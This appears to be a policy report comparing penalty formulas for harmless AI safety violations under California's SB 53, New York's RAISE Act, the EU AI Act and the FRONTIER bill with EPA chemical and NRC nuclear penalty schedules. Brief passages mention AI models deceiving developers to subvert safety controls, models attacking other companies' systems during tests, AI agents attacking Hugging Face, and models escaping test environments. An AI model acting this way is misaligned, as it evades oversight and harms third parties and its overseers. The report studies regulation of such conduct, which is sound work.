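# Penalty formulas for AI safety violations that cause no harm

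## What AI safety laws penalise today, and how the amount is set

A penalty schedule is a published table or formula for calculating a fine from the features of a violation. Regulators of toxic chemicals, nuclear plants, electricity grids and nursing homes use such schedules to fine companies for dangerous conduct, including conduct that injured nobody. In the past few years, lawmakers have begun to set fines for companies that build advanced AI models and breach their safety duties, most prominently in the European Union, California and New York. The American laws have no schedule; they set a maximum fine and leave the amount below it almost entirely to whoever brings or decides the case.

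The plainest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes a large developer that breaks one of the listed duties liable for a civil penalty "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation. The clause doesn't define severity or list factors to weigh. It also has no rule for counting violations, so a lapse that lasts a month could be one violation or thirty. An Attorney General who wants $400,000 for one breach and $900,000 for another has to work out the reasons without guidance from the clause, and the developer can't reliably predict either figure.

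### What a schedule contains

Under most schedules, officials calculate the penalty in roughly the same order, though the details vary a good deal between regulators. They begin with the gravity-based penalty, a figure for the violation itself before any adjustment for the violator. They usually take this figure from a grid. A violation's place on the grid depends on its nature (the kind of duty the company broke, such as a duty to test, to control a hazard or to report), its circumstances (how likely the violation was to lead to harm) and its extent (how much harm it could have led to, and to how many people). Circumstances and extent together describe the potential harm, regardless of whether anyone got hurt.

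The next step is to count the violations. The unit of violation is whatever the law treats as one violation, which may be a day, a transaction, a document or a model. The unit can change the total more than anything else in the formula, because a daily unit multiplies the penalty for a three-month lapse by about ninety.

The official then adjusts the figure for the company's culpability, meaning how far it is to blame, raising it for a deliberate breach and lowering it for an honest mistake. Some schedules add the economic benefit, which is the money the company saved or earned by not complying. Some reduce the total to the company's ability to pay, meaning what it can pay without going out of business. The final penalty cannot exceed the statutory cap, the most the law allows for one violation.

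Leaving ability to pay aside, a simple version looks like this:

penalty = the smaller of (N × C) and (N × G × (1 + a) + B)

Here G is the gravity-based penalty, N the number of violations, a the adjustment for culpability, B the economic benefit and C the statutory cap. In a hypothetical example, a schedule sets a penalty of $50,000 for each missed safety test, and a company has missed four, for a total of $200,000. Because the company acted knowingly, the official adds 25%, which raises the penalty to $250,000. The company saved $80,000 by skipping the tests, and adding that brings the total to $330,000. If the statute caps the penalty at $75,000 per violation, the company pays the maximum for four violations, $300,000.

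Of all these letters SB 53 fixes only C.

### Breaches that hurt nobody

Realised harm is injury, loss or damage caused by a violation. A harm-based sanction applies only after such harm has occurred. An act-based sanction applies to the dangerous act itself, even if no harm follows, just as a driver can get a speeding ticket on an empty road.

SB 53 is act-based because none of the violations it penalises requires an injury. The Act concerns frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but its penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries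 of their risk assessments and report serious incidents. The safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", is the developer's set of rules for assessing and limiting the severe risks of its models. The penalties cover failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework.

"No realised harm" means something different for each violation. A developer that never publishes a framework may still have well-guarded models, but outsiders lose the means of checking, and that loss is hard to quantify.

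Suppose a developer's published framework requires a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and the developer switches the filter off for a month to make the service faster. If nobody with bad intentions uses the service that month, the realised harm is zero. The potential harm may have been very large, but no one can determine its size from the record of what happened. The developer also writes the rule it can later be fined for breaking, so a company with a demanding framework exposes itself to more penalties than a company with a vague one.

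Reporting duties are less clear, because the definition of a reportable incident sometimes includes harm. According to the National Law Review's summary, loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" when it results in death or bodily injury. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert safety controls also counts, even if no one is injured. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to disclose one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can therefore break the reporting duty over an event that hurt no one, but some alarming events without injury may fall outside the duty.

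The same maximum penalty applies to all of these failures. This matters for marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose the lesser violation because the graver one carries a larger penalty. If a court imposed the same penalty for a late quarterly summary as for a month without a safeguard, a company would have no financial reason to prefer the late summary. Presumably the legislature put the word "severity" in the clause to prevent this, but that one word may not be enough.

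### The penalty clauses elsewhere

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the wording of California's law closely and penalises the same failures. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the state attorney general may sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, with the amount again depending on severity. An amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, bringing them near the Californian figure, according to Morrison Foerster's note to clients, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

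Tripling the maximum for repeat offenders is only part of a schedule, since it puts a number on one adjustment, the violator's history. New York also has one penalty that works like a tariff. A developer that operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (a filing about its ownership and contacts) can owe $1,000 for each day, plus any unpaid fees. A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services imposes this penalty itself, after notice and a hearing. Morrison Foerster also notes that the office has broad power to write rules. The office might conceivably use that power to publish criteria for severity. But the attorney general and the courts handle the million-dollar penalties, and it is not obvious that either would have to follow the office's criteria.

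The most detailed American text is still only a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July, has penalties at several levels:

- A developer that operates without a current registration owes a flat $10,000 a day.
- A developer that breaks the bill's transparency and reporting duties owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day that the violation continues is a separate violation. The duty to comply with one's own framework belongs to this group.
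- The same maximum, with the same daily count, applies to "very large" developers that fail to hire a licensed outside verifier or to cooperate with it. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the preceding three years.
- Anyone who disobeys an emergency order owes up to $10 million per violation, again counted daily. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A person who disobeys wilfully also risks a criminal fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

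The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Its definition of a reportable incident is wider than California's because it includes loss of control of a model even when it causes no injury.

The section on verification penalises a very large developer for not hiring the verifier, withholding access, or misrepresenting what it has done about the verifier's findings, but not for being insufficiently safe. A verifier that concludes a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary, who may issue an emergency order. The $10 million penalty applies only if the developer disobeys that order.

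The three penalty levels of $10,000, $1 million and $10 million crudely grade violations by the kind of duty broken. The provisions for the two upper levels give no criterion for choosing an amount and don't use the word "severity". The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write many regulations, including on the contents of frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and the procedure for redactions, but it doesn't call for a penalty schedule.

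The European Union's AI Act scales its maximum fines to the size of the company. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models (broadly capable models such as those behind chatbots) up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a news report from the Swiss site cash.ch, gives inadequate safety precautions as an example of a breach that could lead to such a fine, so a provider can be liable before any damage occurs.

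Article 99 sets a higher maximum fine for practices that the Act bans. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has covered AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Placing such a system on the European market is enough to breach the ban. Here too, legislators set the maximum by the kind of duty breached, and it is more than twice as high for a banned product as for a badly guarded model.

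| Law or bill | Maximum | Who imposes it | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | A court; only the state Attorney General can sue | No; a missing document is enough |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court; the state attorney general sues | No |
| RAISE Act, missing disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
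| AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | No; inadequate safeguards are enough |
| AI Act, Article 99 (banned practices) | €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | No; placing the system on the market is enough |
| FRONTIER bill, transparency and verification duties | $1 million per violation, each day separate | A court; the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general sues | No |
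| FRONTIER bill, registration | $10,000 a day | The same | No |
| FRONTIER bill, emergency orders | $10 million per violation, each day separate | A court; the U.S. Attorney General sues | No; disobeying the order is enough |

The arrangements in the third column affect where a penalty schedule could be used. In the American texts, apart from New York's small daily penalty, an attorney general asks for a sum and a court awards it, so a schedule would have to guide the attorney general, bind the court, or both. In Europe, the Commission both runs the case and sets the fine for general-purpose models, so its position is closer to that of the industrial regulators that already publish schedules.

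### Enforcement up to December 2026

No fine under any of these laws seems to be public yet. No suit or penalty has been reported in California, although OpenAI has been accused of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. New York's Act is not yet in force.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) writes that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *eu draft reveals how brussels will probe and fine ai model providers*.

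Within the month the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because he is a lawyer who represents model providers and watched the process closely. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked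 other companies' systems during tests.

Press accounts describe the Commission's requests for information differently. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls them an investigation of the two companies. Mondaq describes a request for information as a preliminary tool that comes before formal proceedings. That seems the safer description, since the Commission has not announced any proceedings that could end in a fine. However, each request to a model provider must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The first fine in this field could quite possibly be for a bad answer to such a request, which would be a clear case of a violation without harm.

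Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during a test phase, but said they would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On this reading, a developer that tests a dangerous model behind weak barriers commits no breach until the model escapes. The Act's penalties do not depend on harm, but the official's condition comes fairly close to requiring it for models in testing. Punto Informatico expects the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies to start over this question.

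The European Commission's implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedure for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in an Article 101 fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which reproduces the text with a summary, lists its subjects as technical access to models, the choice of independent experts, the opening and closing of proceedings, the provider's written observations, access to the file, confidentiality and limitation periods. The list does not include a method for calculating the fine. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the newly banned practices, open for comment until 8 January 2027, but these concern how the bans apply, not how large a fine should be.

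The FRONTIER bill has made little progress. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so any version that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

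The rewrite also changes which state penalties would still apply. The July text would stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would all become federal matters. The new version would displace only state laws that are less strict. Politico's account, as Lau and colleagues relay it, contains no penalty amounts, so the July figures are still the ones to use.

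### A case to compare them by

Ways of setting a fine are easier to compare on one set of facts. A hypothetical developer has a worldwide annual turnover of $20 billion. Its published safety framework requires a certain safeguard on one of its models, but the company runs the model without it for 30 days and gains $60 million by doing so. The computing used to train the model cost $1 billion. The breach harms no one and had a one-in-four chance of being detected.

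Each of these numbers is the basis for an actual or proposed way of setting fines. The AI Act uses turnover. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, used the cost of computing. The gain and the chance of getting caught come from the economic theory of deterrence.

The statutory ceilings need only a little arithmetic:

- **SB 53:** $1 million, if the whole lapse is one violation.
- **FRONTIER bill:** 30 days × $1 million = $30 million.
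- **AI Act:** 3% of $20 billion = $600 million. This assumes that the model is on the EU market and that running it without the safeguard breaches the Act's own duties as well as the company's framework.

For the same thirty-day violation, the highest maximum fine is 600 times the lowest. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about whether a fine should grow with the company. SB 53 and the federal bill differ because of how they count days. Both allow $1 million per violation, but the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation. If a California court read SB 53 the same way, its maximum would also be $30 million.

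## Scoring the risk created: the formula used for toxic chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a penalty table for toxic chemicals since 1980. It is the main working model for the view that a fine should match the danger a violation created, whether or not harm resulted. If a shop sells a banned and potentially lethal product, EPA starts from the same figure whether the buyers fell ill or never opened the tin. A California court has no such table when it must decide how severe a thirty-day lapse was and how many violations it contained.

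The legal basis is section 16 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 federal law on industrial chemicals. In setting a civil penalty, EPA "shall take into account the nature, circumstances, extent, and gravity of the violation". It must also consider the violator's ability to pay, the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business, its history of similar violations, its culpability, and "such other matters as justice may require". Congress set these factors and a maximum penalty, and left EPA to decide how to calculate the amount. EPA staff propose a sum, an EPA judge rules on it, and the company can appeal to a board inside the agency. Under the American AI laws, an ordinary court decides the penalty instead.

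EPA first published its method in 1980, in *Guidelines for Assessment of Civil Penalties Under Sect. 16 of TSCA*, and then wrote separate policies for different parts of the Act. It began to merge them in its *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy*, which has the current dollar amounts and was issued on 17 January 2025, three days before a change of president. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell called the policy's lasting relevance "unclear" in *EPA Releases New TSCA and FIFRA Enforcement Policies*.

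The policy probably still applies. The September 2025 update of EPA's *Waste, Chemical and Cleanup Enforcement Policy, Guidance and Publications* still listed it, though EPA can change the policy without telling the public. So far the policy has detailed rules only for section 6(a) of the Act, which covers chemicals that EPA has already found to pose an unreasonable risk. For reporting duties, staff still use the policy in EPA (1999), under which a civil penalty is the normal response to most violations.

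### From the duty to the dollar figure

Officials start with the nature of the duty. EPA sorts duties into three kinds:

- **Hazard assessment:** duties to give EPA the information it needs to judge a chemical, such as notifying it of a new substance and reporting truthfully.
- **Chemical control:** limits on how companies make, handle, sell or dispose of a chemical.
- **Control-associated data-gathering:** record-keeping that lets EPA check whether a control works and whether companies obey it.

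The penalty grid has no axis for nature, but the kind of duty helps to determine the other two scores.

The next score, the circumstances level, measures the likelihood of harm. It has six levels, two each in a high, a medium and a low range. EPA has assigned a range to each type of duty in advance, so officials don't estimate the likelihood afresh in each case. Under section 6(a), breaking a ban or restriction on making, selling, using or disposing of a chemical falls in the high range, and so does failing to test. Leaving out a required warning falls in the medium range, and giving one slightly late or with a minor defect falls in the low range. Staff then pick one of the two levels within the range.

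At this stage, EPA says, "An after-the-fact determination whether harm actually occurred is irrelevant." Actual harm can still affect the penalty in limited circumstances. For example, EPA normally won't collect more than a company can pay, but it reserves the right to do so if the violation did widespread or permanent damage.

To set the extent level for section 6(a) chemicals, officials combine the injury that the chemical can cause with the people or environment it might have reached. They usually take the type of injury from EPA's earlier scientific evaluation of the chemical. This is how the two combine:

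| Possible injury | General public, a vulnerable person, or widespread environmental impact | Small group with no vulnerable person, local environmental impact, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Death or acute poisoning | Major | Major |
| Cancer, reproductive harm or chronic organ damage | Major | Major |
| Skin irritation, corrosion or sensitisation | Significant | Minor |
| Other acute or chronic injury | Major | Significant |
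| Damage to the environment | Major | Significant |

Vulnerable people include children, pregnant women, the elderly and workers. EPA presumes that any group a section 6(a) violation might have affected included at least one of them, unless the company persuades it otherwise. A violation that might have led one worker to breathe the chemical therefore goes in the same column as one involving a product sold nationwide. When staff can't tell who might have been affected, they use the right-hand column, which gives the company the benefit of the doubt. This is hard to reconcile with the presumption about vulnerable people, and the policy doesn't explain how the two fit together.

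For the most dangerous chemicals, the columns make no difference. A violation that could have killed one person and one that could have killed a thousand are both "major", the highest category. The number of people at risk affects the total mainly through the count of violations.

With the two levels settled, officials read the gravity-based penalty from the matrix:

| Circumstances level | Major extent | Significant extent | Minor extent |
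|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high) | $49,772 | $32,988 | $9,702 |
| 2 (high) | $38,810 | $25,226 | $5,821 |
| 3 (medium) | $29,107 | $19,405 | $2,911 |
| 4 (medium) | $19,405 | $11,643 | $1,940 |
| 5 (low) | $9,702 | $5,821 | $970 |
| 6 (low) | $3,881 | $2,523 | $388 |

The largest penalty in the matrix is about 128 times the smallest. Likelihood affects the penalty more than extent does. Moving from level 1 to level 6 divides the penalty by 13 or more, depending on the column, while moving from major to minor extent divides it by between 5 and 10. For a purely technical violation that creates no risk, staff can send a notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine, instead of using the matrix, provided that the company hasn't already had a notice for a similar violation.

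The figure in the top left corner is also the statutory cap. *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (eCFR, 2026), a federal regulation, lists the maximum under section 16 as $49,772 per violation. Congress set it at $25,000, and inflation adjustments have roughly doubled it. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data that the law requires for the calculation, according to the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026). Agencies therefore continue to use the 2025 amounts.

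### A shop that sold a lethal product

In one of EPA's examples, a retailer sold ten products in six transactions. The products contained a chemical that EPA had banned from retail sale because a short exposure can kill.

1. The ban limits who may sell the chemical, so its nature is chemical control.
2. Breaking a ban falls in the high range for circumstances. EPA uses level 1 in the example.
3. The possible injury is death, so the extent is major whoever the customers were.
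4. The matrix gives $49,772 for level 1 and major extent.
5. EPA usually counts sales by transaction, so there are six violations: 6 × $49,772 = $298,632.
6. The case involves only one type of violation, so there is nothing to add.

EPA's example stops there, but in a real case officials would then adjust the sum based on the violator. They can add up to 25% for culpability if the company broke the rule wilfully, or if it both understood the hazard and had significant control over the situation. A company with only the knowledge or only the control gets no adjustment, and EPA treats this as the normal case.

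To assess a firm's history of violations, officials look for a final order over a similar violation in the previous five years. They add 50% for a second violation of the same section of the Act and 100% for a third, or half those percentages if the earlier violation concerned a different section. A fourth violation generally leads EPA to seek criminal sanctions or a court order. Parent companies and their subsidiaries mostly share a record, so a firm usually can't clear its record by moving the work to another unit.

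Neither increase would affect this retailer, because EPA cannot charge more than the statutory cap for a violation and the retailer is already at the cap for all six. A shop that knew the product could kill would owe the same civil penalty as one that had overlooked the ban, although EPA could refer the shop that knew for prosecution. Officials could still take off up to 15% for a good-faith effort to comply or a quick settlement, which would lower the penalty to as little as $253,837.

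Penalties lower in the matrix can increase more before they reach the cap. In another of EPA's examples, a company made 47 sales of a lethal chemical without the required notice of its risks. This is a medium-range violation, and at $29,107 per sale the total is $1,368,029. If the company had acted wilfully and had one earlier order under the same section, increases of 25% and 50% would apply. Officials calculate both from the original sum, so the penalty for each violation would rise by 75% to $50,937. This is just above the cap of $49,772, so the company would owe 47 × $49,772, or $2,339,284.

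Officials can make further changes for the money the company gained by not complying, for voluntary disclosure and for ability to pay.

### Counting violations

The matrix gives an amount for one violation, and EPA charges separately for every requirement broken, every chemical involved and every unit of violation. A company that illegally sells two chemicals together in four transactions has committed eight violations.

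The unit EPA counts depends on the activity. It usually counts transactions for sales and warnings, and days for making, importing, processing, using or disposing of a chemical. For plans, tests and records, the count depends on whether the requirement was one-time or ongoing.

Suppose a rule requires a factory to write a plan for limiting its workers' exposure to a chemical, follow the plan and keep a record of it. EPA's policy distinguishes among these three requirements, though the thirty days and the totals below are hypothetical. The totals assume major extent and the higher level in each range.

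| What went wrong for 30 days | Amount in the matrix | Violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory never wrote the plan | $49,772 | 1 | $49,772 |
| It did not follow the plan | $49,772 | 30 | $1,493,160 |
| It kept no record of the plan | $9,702 | 30 | $291,060 |

The first two rows have the same likelihood and extent of harm, but the difference in count raises the penalty from less than $50,000 to nearly $1.5 million. In the third row, EPA scores poor record-keeping much lower than a missing plan, yet after a month of daily counts its penalty is almost six times as large. EPA can avoid this result by charging all three violations, since it treats them as separate and a factory with no plan has presumably committed them all. But a company that looked only at the matrix would be misled about which violation costs more.

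The number of violations depends on how a policy counts days of production. An older policy for new chemicals, in the copy posted by EPA (2016), counted a batch that took several days to make as production only when it was finished. The 2025 policy counts each day on which any work takes place, because every day of handling is another opportunity for exposure. If both policies covered the same chemical, a five-day batch would count as one violation under the older policy and five under the 2025 policy.

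Officials can also count items instead of transactions when a few large deals could spread many dangerous products. In EPA's example, a company sold 215 cases of a lethal product in 47 transactions. The total penalty would be $2,339,284 if counted by transaction and $10,700,980 if counted by case.

EPA prefers to count the cases here, and then applies an optional discount for large numbers of identical violations. In each hundred, the first 20 count in full, the next 30 at half and the last 50 at a fifth, so a hundred violations count as 45. The 215 cases count as 105, and the penalty is $5,226,060.

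This discount can reverse marginal deterrence, because it is meant only for cases with at least 100 identical violations. At the top rate, 99 illegal sales would cost $4,927,428. If EPA granted the discount, 100 sales would cost $2,239,740, and a seller would have to make 209 to owe as much as one that stopped at 99. Officials don't have to grant the discount, and EPA's headquarters must approve any reduction to less than 60% of the full amount. The graduated count always reduces the penalty by more than that, so every such discount would need headquarters' approval.

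### DIC Americas and the five missing reports

The products in those examples could have poisoned somebody. DIC Americas, a company in New Jersey that imported chemicals, got into trouble over forms.

To update its national inventory of chemicals in 1986, EPA required companies to file a report, called a Form U, for each listed substance they had made or imported above a certain quantity. DIC filed reports for 18 chemicals. EPA inspected the company in 1989, asked for a list of its imports, and found five chemicals on it that DIC had not reported. It sought a penalty of $17,000 for each, or $85,000 in total.

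*In re DIC Americas, Inc* (1995), a final ruling by EPA's internal Environmental Appeals Board, shows how officials had scored the violations. They classed the duty to file as a hazard assessment duty and rated the circumstances level 1, the highest, and the extent significant. No one had to show that the five chemicals had hurt or even reached anybody. The EPA judge who first heard the case described the harm as the "absence of complete information" from DIC in the inventory.

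An unfiled report gets the same likelihood score as the sale of a lethal product because EPA counts damage to its own ability to regulate as a kind of harm. EPA used these reports to decide which chemicals to investigate and test, and to estimate how far people and the environment might be exposed to them. A regulator that doesn't know a company is importing a substance has little reason to test or restrict it. Because the reports come in at an early stage, an error in them can also affect every later decision. A false or missing report can therefore leave people exposed to a toxic chemical for longer.

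Under EPA's 2025 policy, a missing document scores high if the agency needed it to discover a danger. A missing record about a chemical that EPA already regulates usually scores in the medium or low range, because the agency already knows about the danger and needs the record only to check compliance.

DIC did not dispute that it had broken the rule. It argued that the matrix treated every missing report as highly likely to do damage, and that the judge had ignored evidence that these five reports would have made little difference to EPA's work. It asked for a penalty of $500 per report. It also pointed out that the omissions were inadvertent, that its staff had been courteous to the inspectors, and that it had computerised its records and had since filed the forms.

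EPA replied that DIC had not filed the missing forms until about three months after the formal complaint, and that DIC had installed the computer system before the inspection, as an ordinary business decision. The Environmental Appeals Board found nothing to justify a reduction. On the main point, it agreed with EPA that an incomplete database loses much of its value.

DIC's objection has some merit. A score for a whole type of violation will be too high in some individual cases, and the case of a company that had reported 18 of 23 chemicals may have been one of them. But if each company could escape a serious penalty by showing that its missing entry would have changed nothing, the inventory could accumulate many gaps that were each harmless on their own. EPA would also have to work out, years later, what it might have done with information it never had. Scoring by type avoids that inquiry,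 but it is somewhat unfair to companies whose omissions were trivial.

Limiting the number of days charged did far more than the matrix to keep the penalty modest. TSCA allows a separate penalty for each day of a violation, but EPA's policy at the time was to charge for only one day when a company missed this particular report. DIC's forms were due by 23 December 1986 and arrived on 17 December 1990, 1,455 days late. At $17,000 a day, the company would have owed about $24.7 million for each chemical and nearly $124 million altogether, an absurd sum that no one proposed.

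The penalty has hardly changed since then as a share of the cap. The $17,000 was 68% of the cap then, and the $32,988 in the same cell of today's matrix is 66% of the current cap. Five such violations would now total $164,940.

### Why officials defend the formula, and how far it binds them

EPA's regional offices bring many of these cases, and the reason officials most often give for using a formula is consistency. According to the Environmental Appeals Board, EPA wrote its penalty policies so that regional staff would assess penalties fairly, consistently and appropriately. The judge in the DIC case thought it useful for the government to start from a common figure, even though she might decide on a different one. The matrix also lets officials explain a penalty briefly, because the reasons for each score are already published.

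A second advantage is that penalties are predictable. A company can find the duty in the policy, see that breaching a ban falls in the high range and a slightly defective label in the low range, and estimate the penalty for each. If the company knew only the maximum penalty, it couldn't tell that the smaller violation carries a lower one.

The formula also lets EPA impose penalties before anyone is hurt. EPA reasons that each illegal sale is a separate opportunity for injury, so the violation is complete once the sale takes place. This is especially useful for chemicals, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure and may be impossible to trace to one product. If EPA had to wait for a proven injury, it could not act in time on many of the most dangerous sales.

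These advantages apply more to the score than to the total. Officials choose between two levels in each range, and at the top of the matrix that choice changes the penalty by $10,962 per violation. They also choose whether to count transactions or items and whether to grant the discount. Two careful officials could both follow the text and arrive at $2.3 million and $10.7 million for the same 215 cases of a lethal product. A company can predict the penalty for a single bad sale quite well, but not for a large enforcement case, which involves far more money.

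The formula also depends on EPA's earlier evaluation of the chemical. Before anyone applies the section 6(a) rules, EPA has identified the injuries the chemical can cause and found that its risk is unreasonable. The officials who calculate the fine therefore don't have to establish that the chemical is dangerous. They look up the conclusions of the agency's scientists and use the matrix to convert them into a dollar amount.

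EPA describes the policy as guidance for its own staff, who should make "case-by-case enforcement choices", and reserves the right to depart from it at any time. An EPA judge must consider the policy and can set a different penalty, but must give reasons for doing so.

In practice this freedom is more useful to the agency than to companies. EPA can depart from the matrix when it thinks a case warrants it, but a company has no right to hold officials to the published figure. If a judge stays within the published range, the Environmental Appeals Board generally won't substitute its own figure unless the company shows a clear error or an abuse of discretion. DIC had a two-day hearing before a judge who said she was willing to reduce the penalty, and it still paid the amount in the matrix.

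## How nuclear, electricity, nursing-home and workplace regulators penalise danger without injury

EPA ignores actual harm when it scores a violation on its chemical matrix. Four other systems also penalise companies for dangers that injured nobody, but each takes actual harm into account at some point. At American nuclear plants, actual harm often determines whether officials consider a fine at all, while in British workplaces it can move a fine into a higher band.

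### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian reactors and many other users of radioactive material. It first published an enforcement policy in 1980. Under the August 2025 text in NRC (2025), officials weigh four factors to decide how serious a violation is:

- **Actual consequences**, such as a release of radiation, an overexposed worker or a damaged reactor core.
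- **Potential consequences**, meaning that the violation created a credible route to such an event.
- **Damage to oversight**, such as false information or a missing report.
- **Wilfulness**, which covers careless disregard of a rule as well as deliberate breaches.

The word "credible" limits the second factor to realistic scenarios, so officials can't reach a high score by imagining the worst possible reactor accident.

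They then assign a severity level from I to IV. Level I covers violations that led, or could have led, to serious consequences. The consequences are "significant" at Level II, "moderate" at Level III and slight at Level IV. An accident and a near miss can therefore get the same level, though luck still affects the level. If a safety system fails when it is needed in an emergency, the violation is typically Level I. If the system was out of action but never needed, the violation is typically Level II for a long outage and Level III for a short one.

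The base penalty depends on the violation's level and the type of licensee. At Level I it is $360,000 for a power reactor and $18,000 for a research reactor or a hospital, because a power reactor holds more nuclear material and could do more damage. The penalty is 80% of the Level I amount at Level II and 50% at Level III. Level IV violations normally carry no fine.

The regulator then asks whether the company found the problem itself and whether it fixed the problem promptly and thoroughly. A company that did both normally pays nothing, even at Level I. A company that did only one pays the base penalty, and a company that did neither pays double. For a first Level III violation that wasn't wilful, the regulator considers only the fix, and the penalty is either zero or the base amount.

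The doubling runs into the statutory cap, which NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) left at $372,240 per violation per day. For a power reactor that gets no credit for either step, the figures for a single day are:

| Severity level | Base penalty | Doubled | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $360,000 | $720,000 | $372,240 |
| II | $288,000 | $576,000 | $372,240 |
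| III | $180,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |

A company that neither found nor fixed its problem pays almost the same for a moderate violation as for the most serious one. The NRC can widen the gap by charging for additional days when a company knew of a violation of at least Level III and had a clear chance to correct it, but didn't.

Officials here judge missing reports more individually than EPA does. Unless one of the policy's examples covers the case, the severity depends on the event that the company should have reported. Officials may also treat a late report as less severe than a missing one, and they normally don't cite a company for failing to report an event it didn't know about. This is close to what DIC Americas wanted from EPA when it argued that its five missing forms had made little difference. The drawback is that officials must investigate the underlying event before they can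 score the failure to report it.

The policy also defines a "substantial potential for overexposure" as a case in which a radiation dose stayed within the limits only by luck. Officials then look at whether the company had adequate control of the situation, rather than at the dose.

However, inspectors rate most violations at working power reactors by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. Where they can, they estimate how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. Red generally means an increase of more than one in 10,000 per year of operation. These findings normally lead to closer inspection instead of a fine, unless the violation had actual consequences. Wilful violations and those that interfere with oversight are still rated by severity level.

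The NRC usually considers a fine for an unintentional violation at a power plant only if the violation has had actual consequences. Its policy can put a harmless violation in the top severity level, but a company may face no penalty for unintentionally creating a grave danger.

The NRC revised the policy in February 2026. The summary in NRC (2026) lists new examples of violations and the removal of the colour descriptions, but no change to the severity levels or the doubling. In 2025, one NRC commissioner commenting on the revision agreed with keeping both routes for wilful violations and violations that affect oversight.

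### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure, but there was no accident and no release of radiation.

Nobody knows exactly how close Davis-Besse came to a major accident. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports that NRC official Virgilio believed the safety systems would have averted a disaster if they were working properly. But he also thought the hole could have started a chain of failures ending in a major accident.

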